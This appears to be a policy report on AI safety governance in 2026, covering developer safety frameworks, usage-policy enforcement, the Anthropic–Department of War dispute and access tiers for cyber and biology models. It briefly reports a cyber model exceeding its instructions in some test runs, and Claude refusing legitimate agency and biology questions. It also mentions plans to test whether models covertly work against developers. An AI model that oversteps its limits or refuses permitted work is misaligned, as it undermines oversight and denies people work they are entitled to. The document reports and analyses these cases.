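OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to follow from start to finish. The company sets performance levels in advance that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Its tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but they cannot establish that it has. If the tests don't settle the question, the company considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and evaluations by outside organisations. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the available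 evidence. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards in response, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

This procedure can err on the side of caution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that on August 6, 2026, after a few days of internal tests on a forthcoming model called Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day. After more tests, it determined that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems,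 without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's governance framework also describes the practice the company followed here, which is to treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot show otherwise. This places the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, which is probably the best approach when some judgements will be wrong.

A more recent system ties an engineering control to human approval. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to track and stop research jobs. When a researcher starts a job, the job requests an identity number, which it presents each time it needs output from a model. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room begins denying the job's requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, the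 software denies all requests.

OpenAI put this mechanism in the software that runs its models rather than in the code for each job, because researchers constantly write and change that code. This choice also fits the hierarchy of controls, since the protection doesn't depend on researchers remembering to include it.

However, OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents. Control Room can check that a job has an approval, but not whether the approver read the evidence properly. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that full safety cases were an aspiration and that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The evidence in the safety cases it approved two months later may therefore fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept.

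### What outsiders propose

Developers are not alone in leaning on procedures. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), researchers collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents, including academic papers, government guidance, a draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI and a Californian bill. They managed to classify 815 of these under four headings:

- Operational process controls, which cover how an organisation tests, deploys and monitors a system, were the largest group, with 295 measures (36% of those classified).
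- Governance and oversight controls cover formal structures and rules for making decisions.
- Transparency and accountability controls cover disclosure and outside scrutiny.
- Technical and security controls cover safeguards that secure a system or constrain what a model does.

The operational group was the largest, so the technical group had at most 294 measures, and at least 64% of the classified proposals fell outside it. The two most common subcategories were testing and auditing, with 127 measures, and risk management, with 125. The documents rarely mentioned ways of aligning models with human goals and values, which the researchers considered a notable gap.

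These figures count proposals rather than what companies do, and the researchers warn that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance or rate of adoption. The headings do not match the sorting rule either. "Post-deployment monitoring", for example, accounts for 50 measures and could include much software. "Risk management" is so broad that, as the researchers point out, an organisation could do almost anything about AI risk and claim to be practising it. Still, the proposals give no sign that outsiders are urging developers towards the top of the hierarchy. Papers and guidance on AI safety mostly propose more process, which is what the frameworks supply.

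### Why so much is left to judgement

Critics accept that developers need some discretion, but object that the frameworks do not say how reliable the safeguards have to be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this objection to the 2025 version. The review considers the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covers the risk that a model misbehaves while OpenAI's own staff are using it. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance.

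In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A buyer of machine guards would want to know how much force a guard can withstand. A comparable promise for AI might give the share of attacks that a filter must stop, or how many days of expert effort to break it the filter must withstand. Without such a figure, the people who approve the release decide what counts as sufficient.

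Developers defend their flexibility by saying that the science is young. Microsoft wrote in its framework that qualitative thresholds allow for different models and contexts while understanding of the risks is still developing. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025 for not setting a threshold for cyber abilities. It thought that by the time models had those abilities, it might have learned that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities.

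This is a fair argument about thresholds, since a company that sets the wrong one may spend years guarding against the wrong thing. It is weaker about assurance, because a developer can be unsure which abilities will matter and still say how often a safeguard it has decided to use may fail. xAI, for example, put a number on its refusals, though that number is open to doubt.

The commercial argument is harder to dismiss. A company that holds back a model or pays for extra monitoring bears the cost alone if its competitors do neither. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and described this as a competitive sacrifice made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that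 more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. This competitive pressure explains why a developer might keep its promises loose, but it is also a reason to doubt that the developer will keep those promises when doing so becomes expensive.

### How binding are the frameworks?

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer loosening a promise. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. As late as 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the stronger safeguards.

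Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company could make the change because the policy is, in its own words, a "voluntary framework".

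In place of the pledge, Anthropic offers more disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, now has chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. The roadmap sets dated goals, and Anthropic judges whether it has met them. One goal was to build an internal method of attacking its own chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or outperform the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison Anthropic ran itself. If that is right, Anthropic has moved part of an administrative control closer to an engineering one, because it no longer has to wait for outsiders to volunteer.

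OpenAI is revising its rules as well. It announced in August 2026 that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 do not include a replacement.

A company can pause without having pledged to do so. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, about nine months after giving up its commitment, and that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI's suspension was also voluntary. These pauses suggest that the people in charge sometimes act more cautiously than their rules require, but customers, regulators and rivals cannot base plans on that caution as they could on a rule.

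Laws have begun to make these frameworks binding. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But the developer still writes the framework. The passages that METR quotes require it to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but do not specify where those thresholds should be. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

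The EU's code of practice is a little more demanding. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from defining only tiers that the model it is about to sell has already reached. The requirement that tiers be measurable fits poorly with Microsoft's preference for qualitative thresholds, though a company could perhaps meet it by attaching test scores to qualitative descriptions.

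OpenAI keeps two frameworks. It designates its governance framework for SB 53 and the EU code, and describes that framework's purpose as meeting baseline legal requirements. Its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further, such as requiring safeguards for a model with Critical capabilities even during development, whatever the plans for releasing it. If SB 53's duty to comply applies only to the designated document, OpenAI's more ambitious promises remain voluntary. No court has settled that question, as far as the published frameworks show.

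The legal framework gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI commits to assess it at least every 12 months, publish material changes with reasons within 30 days, and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether to update the safety report that the EU rules require it to keep. These commitments are themselves administrative controls and can fail in the same ways as the controls they govern. Their main value is that a company can no longer weaken its designated framework quietly.

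California's first big case against a frontier developer suggests that older laws may matter as much. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which both apply to ordinary businesses. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

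If the claim of deception succeeds, a voluntary promise could become enforceable because a company made it in public and did not keep it. That would give frameworks more force than the companies intended. Companies might also respond by promising less, which would be bad for a system that depends on what they are willing to write down.

OpenAI is also subject to promises it made during its corporate restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that state attorneys general secured commitments from the company about the kind of decisions its staff made around the break-in, such as how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume training. On this view, OpenAI's nonprofit parent has to answer for those decisions.

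Developers can also bring in independent assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on the work, assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. They can therefore learn far more than a published framework would tell them, and can check whether the developer follows its written procedures.

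OpenAI links this work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and five other companies signed in September 2026. Under the accord, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. The company can therefore decide how to respond even if an assessor publishes a damning report.

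The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now say they want something firmer. Anthropic's chief executive sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Within hours, according to InfoCom, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. Progress would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculates them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

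## What do usage policies prevent, and how are they enforced?

After they release a model, frontier developers rely on monitoring and account moderation. Both depend on the usage policy to define misuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Developers make these legally binding by including them in their terms of service or in a model's licence. But stopping a customer who intends to break a rule takes several steps beyond including it in a policy.

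### From a written rule to a closed account

The developer writes the usage policy and the customer accepts it, usually by ticking a box or signing a contract. AI21 Labs, for example, prohibited customers from automatically posting its models' output on public sites where more than 100 people might see it. A marketing firm can comply by having an employee approve each post, but a spammer can accept the same terms and ignore them.

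The developer then needs a way to discover that the spammer has broken the rule, because the policy doesn't provide one. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using automated detection and reports from users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, lists several automated methods in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), including content filters and classifiers. Users can often get around these. Klyman concluded from the weaknesses known in 2024 that even developers who run their own models probably couldn't enforce their policies in many cases.

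Detection is even harder when another company sells access to the model. When Klyman wrote, Amazon Web Services offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 possible prohibitions. Amazon would have had to enforce several different sets of rules, and Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies did so.

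When something looks like a breach, software or an employee decides whether it is one, and either can be wrong. If they decide that the customer broke the rule, the policy gives the developer a contractual ground for acting. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations. A developer may also be able to sue for breach of contract or report a crime. A ban lasts only if identity checks stop the customer from returning under a false name.

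Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation show how much these steps depend on detection. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such cases. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with a list of known illegal images. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for new images. Hash matching suits this crime because investigators have already catalogued many of the files, but there is no comparable list of requests that might help a fraudster or a hacker.

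Developers also decide how hard to look for violations of their policies. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies, and voluntary US commitments asked companies to publish appropriate and inappropriate uses, but neither required enforcement. China went further in 2023 by requiring providers of generative AI to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service.

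### What developers prohibit

Klyman's survey found that, as of April 2024, 26 of 30 developers' policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, the most common subject, compared with 21 for harm to children and only seven each for weapons and surveillance. Klyman suggests that some developers may have been responding more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm. The counts exaggerate the gaps, though, because all 30 developers also prohibited content that breaks the law. A developer without a specific rule on weapons could still ban a customer who was building an illegal one.

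OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta explicitly prohibited weapons-related content at that time, while Google did not. Google prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted some kinds of surveillance. Klyman does not name Meta among the developers that restricted surveillance. These differences matter less for cyberattacks, since most are crimes and fall under the general rule against illegal content.

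A general rule against illegal use does not restrict a government acting within its own laws. A state can lawfully build weapons, monitor people and break into foreign computers, so only a specific prohibition would stop it from using a model for these purposes. Developers have sometimes removed such prohibitions. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Since then, Anthropic's refusal to drop two restrictions on military use has led to litigation with the US government.

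Outsiders can now also see some enforcement figures. Klyman complained that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and Anthropic has since begun publishing the number of accounts it bans.

### What a policy does for people who mean well

Klyman points out that most users are not bad actors and may follow a policy even when nobody enforces it. This supports policies less than it seems to, because people with no interest in prohibited content would have produced little of it anyway. A policy makes more of a difference to someone like the marketing firm, which might have caused harm without realising its plan was a problem. It also has more influence over companies, whose lawyers worry about breaking a contract, than over the average individual.

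A usage policy may be most useful as a guide for the developer's own engineers. OpenAI reported that it had removed some content that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's training data and had trained the model to refuse certain requests. The risks that Meta tried to reduce when it trained Llama 2 correspond to the prohibitions in that model's licence. Anthropic also used its policy to test whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests by wrongly treating them as violations. In these cases, an administrative control set the target for engineering controls, which work even on people who have never read the policy. An omission or a poorly defined prohibition in the policy can therefore carry over into those controls.

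Policies can also shift responsibility to people who are poorly placed to bear it. Meta's Llama licences required users to cover the company's losses if a third party made a claim over their use of the model. Klyman gives the example of a rule against self-harm content. It may be reasonable to hold someone responsible for spreading such material maliciously, but a user who is thinking of self-harm and turns to a model for help is in no position to take responsibility for the model's safety.

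### Why ban counts do not measure reliability

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It reported 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

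The last increase is almost eightfold, but better detection is only one possible cause. Anthropic may also have had more customers or more offenders, or counted more kinds of ban. Its August 2025 page described action against users who broke the Usage Policy, whereas the 2026 pages also mention its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban. The total would count such a ban the same as a ban for fraud, even if the user only wanted help with homework.

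The latest figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day. If an employee spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would need roughly 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Software therefore probably makes most of the decisions, which makes this part of enforcement more like an engineering control.

Appeals give only a partial view of wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4%. The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Appeals equalled only 3.5% of bans in the first half of 2026, and many people Anthropic banned by mistake may have gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

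Neither set of figures includes the offenders Anthropic never caught. A developer's catch rate is the number of offenders it banned divided by the total number of offenders, and only the first number is even partly public. A developer that reports banning 1,000 offenders may have caught 91% of 1,100 or 1% of 100,000.

Developers could estimate the missing number in several ways:

- They could review a random sample of accounts, including those that no filter had flagged. If 20 accounts out of 10,000 had broken a rule, about 0.2% of all accounts would probably have done so. This works for common breaches such as spam, but a sample of that size would almost certainly miss something as rare as a person planning a biological attack.
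- Testers could open ordinary accounts, break particular rules, and record how many accounts the developer closed and how quickly. The Frontier Model Forum lists attacks by internal and external testers among the ways to assess safeguards. The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of.
- Developers could check cases that others discovered first. If police, victims and other companies uncovered 50 cases, and the developer had already banned the accounts in 10 of them, its detection rate for such cases would be about 20%. This might be too low as an overall estimate, because outsiders are less likely to hear of misuse that the developer stopped early.

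Independent researchers could run some of these tests, but usage policies can hinder them. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers that found none had a comprehensive exemption for research. A researcher who broke the rules to test whether a developer enforces them could therefore lose their account.

### A breach that Anthropic found and stopped

Even a perfect detection rate would not measure how much harm offenders did before they were banned. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the authorities and the affected organisations. By then, the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

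The group had ignored the policy, which is unsurprising for spies. Anthropic detected the group through monitoring, and its staff closed the accounts, which probably prevented further break-ins. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had shut down Chinese-sponsored cyberattacks that "attempted to abuse Claude". If he meant this campaign, "attempted" understates what happened, because some of the intrusions succeeded.

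The case would add a handful of banned accounts to an enforcement total in the millions. The time between the first breach and the ban, and the number of victims in that time, would be more informative. A ban after a week may be good enough for a spammer, but it is too late for a group that needs only a few days to steal a company's files.

### Licences that the developer cannot back up

Anthropic could close the spies' accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to close, so it lacks the most useful sanction. It usually cannot detect misuse either, because it cannot see what people do with their copies. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released the weights of their main model and still prohibited certain uses.

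The remaining sanction is a lawsuit, which might not succeed. Licences for open-weight models are a form of copyright licence, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. Klyman also reports an argument that the restrictions fail even if copyright applies, because a licensee may pass the model on with no duty to enforce them against the next user, and the original developer cannot sue that user either.

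Open-weight developers nevertheless prohibited slightly more uses on average than other developers (24.5 compared with 20). Klyman suggests that developers may give up less by prohibiting a use when they cannot enforce the prohibition against individuals. Standard licences with long lists of restrictions may also contribute to the gap. So may the exclusion from the average of the many open-weight developers that had no usage policy. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and a longer list of prohibitions would not necessarily give more protection.

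These licences do have some effect on businesses. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can be identified and has something to lose if it is sued, and Klyman expects most private companies to comply. The licences therefore have the most influence over users whom a developer could find and sue, and the least over anonymous individuals, including those who intend serious harm. Developers often reuse the same licence, so its restrictions can spread widely. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used the Llama 2 licence.

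### A customer that rejects the terms

The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, was by contrast a known customer of Anthropic with a signed contract, and it was powerful enough to punish Anthropic for insisting on the terms. In January 2026, its head, Pete Hegseth, told senior staff in a memo that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces the court order that quotes the memo.

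In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defends two exceptions that Anthropic wanted to keep. The first is mass surveillance of people in the United States. Amodei argues that the law has not caught up with AI, since the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. The second is fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He argues that current models are not reliable enough for this, though he accepts that such weapons may eventually prove critical to national defence. He also says that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included either use, and that the department was free to choose another supplier.

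The department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, argued that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk, and that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, makes a fuller argument about accountability. It says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

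The department has a reasonable point about accountability, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. The point is less convincing on surveillance, because a promise to stay within the law does not address dangers that Anthropic sees in legal uses. On weapons, both sides appeal to reliability. Anthropic fears that a model will choose the wrong target, and the department fears that it will refuse an order during a battle. Either failure could kill people, and better models might reduce both risks. Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability, but according to Amodei, the department did not accept.

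The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would affect far more of the department's work than the two exceptions Amodei defends.

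After the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

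In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority also decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views.

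According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted two pieces of evidence that Claude might be unreliable in a military operation: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought the law did. A critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. It also raises the concern that the same reasoning could apply to a logistics contractor that refused to send employees into a war zone without protection.

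Claude's training, an engineering control in safety terms, seems to have caused the department as much trouble as the written rule. Mondaq reports that the majority thought this training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. Without that access, Anthropic would have had little chance of detecting a breach or cutting off the customer. It would have depended on the department to keep its word and on the model to refuse prohibited requests.

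Anthropic's terms kept its own model out of some military work. Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for the things Anthropic refused to allow. But the terms could not stop the department from buying other companies' models for those uses, and Amodei reports that it intended to contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three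 major cases since 2018. If the September ruling stands, any developer that wants military contracts will have to consider whether a prohibition in its usage policy could lose it more than the one contract.

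## Can identity checks and access tiers keep out dangerous users?

Developers check customers' identities partly to stop banned users from returning under false names. They also use these checks to decide who may use a model with fewer safeguards, which is much harder because they have to predict what an applicant will do.

### What an identity check can establish

A thorough check has five steps.

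| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Collect details | What the applicant claims | Whether the claims are true |
| Verify them | That the person or company exists and matches the documents | Whether the applicant is acting for somebody else |
| Screen against lists | Whether the applicant is a known offender or under sanctions | Anything about offenders nobody has caught |
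| Judge the stated purpose | That the work is plausible and the applicant has the skills for it | Whether the applicant will do that work and nothing else |
| Monitor use | What the customer does with the model | What the customer does elsewhere with the results |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals who want reduced cyber safeguards to show a physical government-issued photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. These checks can confirm who is applying, but they reveal almost nothing about the person's plans, because somebody preparing a first crime can have a genuine passport and a clean record. Identity checks can still deter people who fear prosecution, because the developer would know whom to report. They are much less likely to deter hackers working for a government that approves of their work.

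Reviewers come closest to testing intent when they judge an applicant's stated purpose, but most of the evidence applicants provide shows competence. For example, companies applying to Anthropic as security testers can offer professional accreditation or proof that they were credited with reporting a software flaw. This helps show that an applicant is a real professional, but a skilled attacker may have the same qualifications. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Independent checks make it harder to invent a career, but they don't help with an applicant who tells the truth about their career and lies about their next project.

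Monitoring is the only step that looks at what customers do with the model. Its drawback is that by then they already have access.

### The tiers for cybersecurity

OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax safeguards for security professionals who look for software flaws, often using the same techniques as attackers. The table combines the two companies' published rules.

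| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| Daybreak Red | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on the most capable general models | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
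| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's most capable cyber model | Daybreak Red customers | A further approval for this model |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Defensive work such as malware analysis | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification and a description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Proof of testing work, background checks and controlled devices |
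| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

A wrongly admitted attacker would gain far more from some tiers than from others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. By this measure, Blue gives an attacker little more than an ordinary account would, so it makes sense for OpenAI to check Red applicants more strictly. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test covered advanced requests. Blue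 may help an attacker more with simpler ones.

The developers do not vet every user of these tiers themselves. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company fills in a form and completes a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, an identity-verification company, before OpenAI reviews its suitability. After approval, the customer's administrators choose the users. Anthropic also leaves this choice to administrators, and for the upper tiers it asks organisations to attest that they run background checks. Anthropic therefore depends on its customers' hiring and supervision. If one security professional in 10,000 would misuse such access, 200 organisations with 75 users each would have one or two such people among their 15,000 users.

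OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers on November 5, 2026, and rated it Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. The broadcaster CNA reports that the model helped OpenAI's researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to offer the model to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Starting with a small group limits the damage from an early mistake, but this schedule leaves OpenAI little time to discover that it has admitted the wrong customer.

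The early users of GPT-6 Cyber included the security teams of Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI monitors cyber tasks and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. It also limits requests that could severely harm essential services. By default, requests from customers' own software must come from networks OpenAI has approved.

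Some of this monitoring is necessary even for trustworthy customers, because the model itself may exceed its instructions. In OpenAI's tests, which left out the safety instructions used in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber still went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

The companies have published only rough figures on how many people they admit. OpenAI says Daybreak includes "thousands" of security professionals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic's earlier programme for selected partners, Project Glasswing, had about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by June 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Neither figure comes with the number of applicants refused or the number of participants later removed for misuse.

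### Two ways to the same model

Anthropic also separates customers by offering the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is the general release, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists.

An attacker can therefore reach the same abilities either by passing the vetting for Mythos or by defeating the safeguards on Fable. Stricter vetting doesn't prevent the second. If defeating the safeguards is already easier than deceiving the staff, Anthropic would gain more security by improving the safeguards.

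Vetting protects a little more at OpenAI, where it controls access to a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber. This is a version of Astra with extra training for security research, and OpenAI told customers that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Someone who defeated Astra's safeguards would still have a weaker tool than an approved customer. The protection is limited, though, because Astra also meets OpenAI's Critical threshold.

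### Biology and national borders

Access programmes for biology put more weight on the applicant's institution. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations that want the specialised biology model to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper governance and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI admitted only US enterprise customers at first and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. It has a separate tier for vetted organisations that want to use its general models for biology, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* collects information about applicants and their proposed work.

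Anthropic initially limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. It was working with the US government on a way for life scientists to use Mythos, and they can now apply through a verification programme.

Granting access through institutions is probably safer than judging each scientist separately, because an institution can supervise its researchers and has a reputation to lose. It also favors people who already work somewhere well known. A dishonest employee of a respected laboratory would benefit from its good name. The approach would also shut out honest scientists who are between jobs, since they would have no institution to apply through.

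Some restrictions depend on location or ownership. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Governments can also restrict access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

Nationality and location are very crude guides to a person's intent. A rule that blocks a whole country shuts out every honest researcher there while doing nothing to stop criminals elsewhere. Such rules make more sense as a way to deny a technology to a rival state's companies, if the developer can identify them.

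### The arithmetic of rare offenders

Even a good check can refuse far more honest people than malicious ones when very few applicants are malicious. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 20 are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones. It admits two malicious applicants and refuses about 2,000 honest people.

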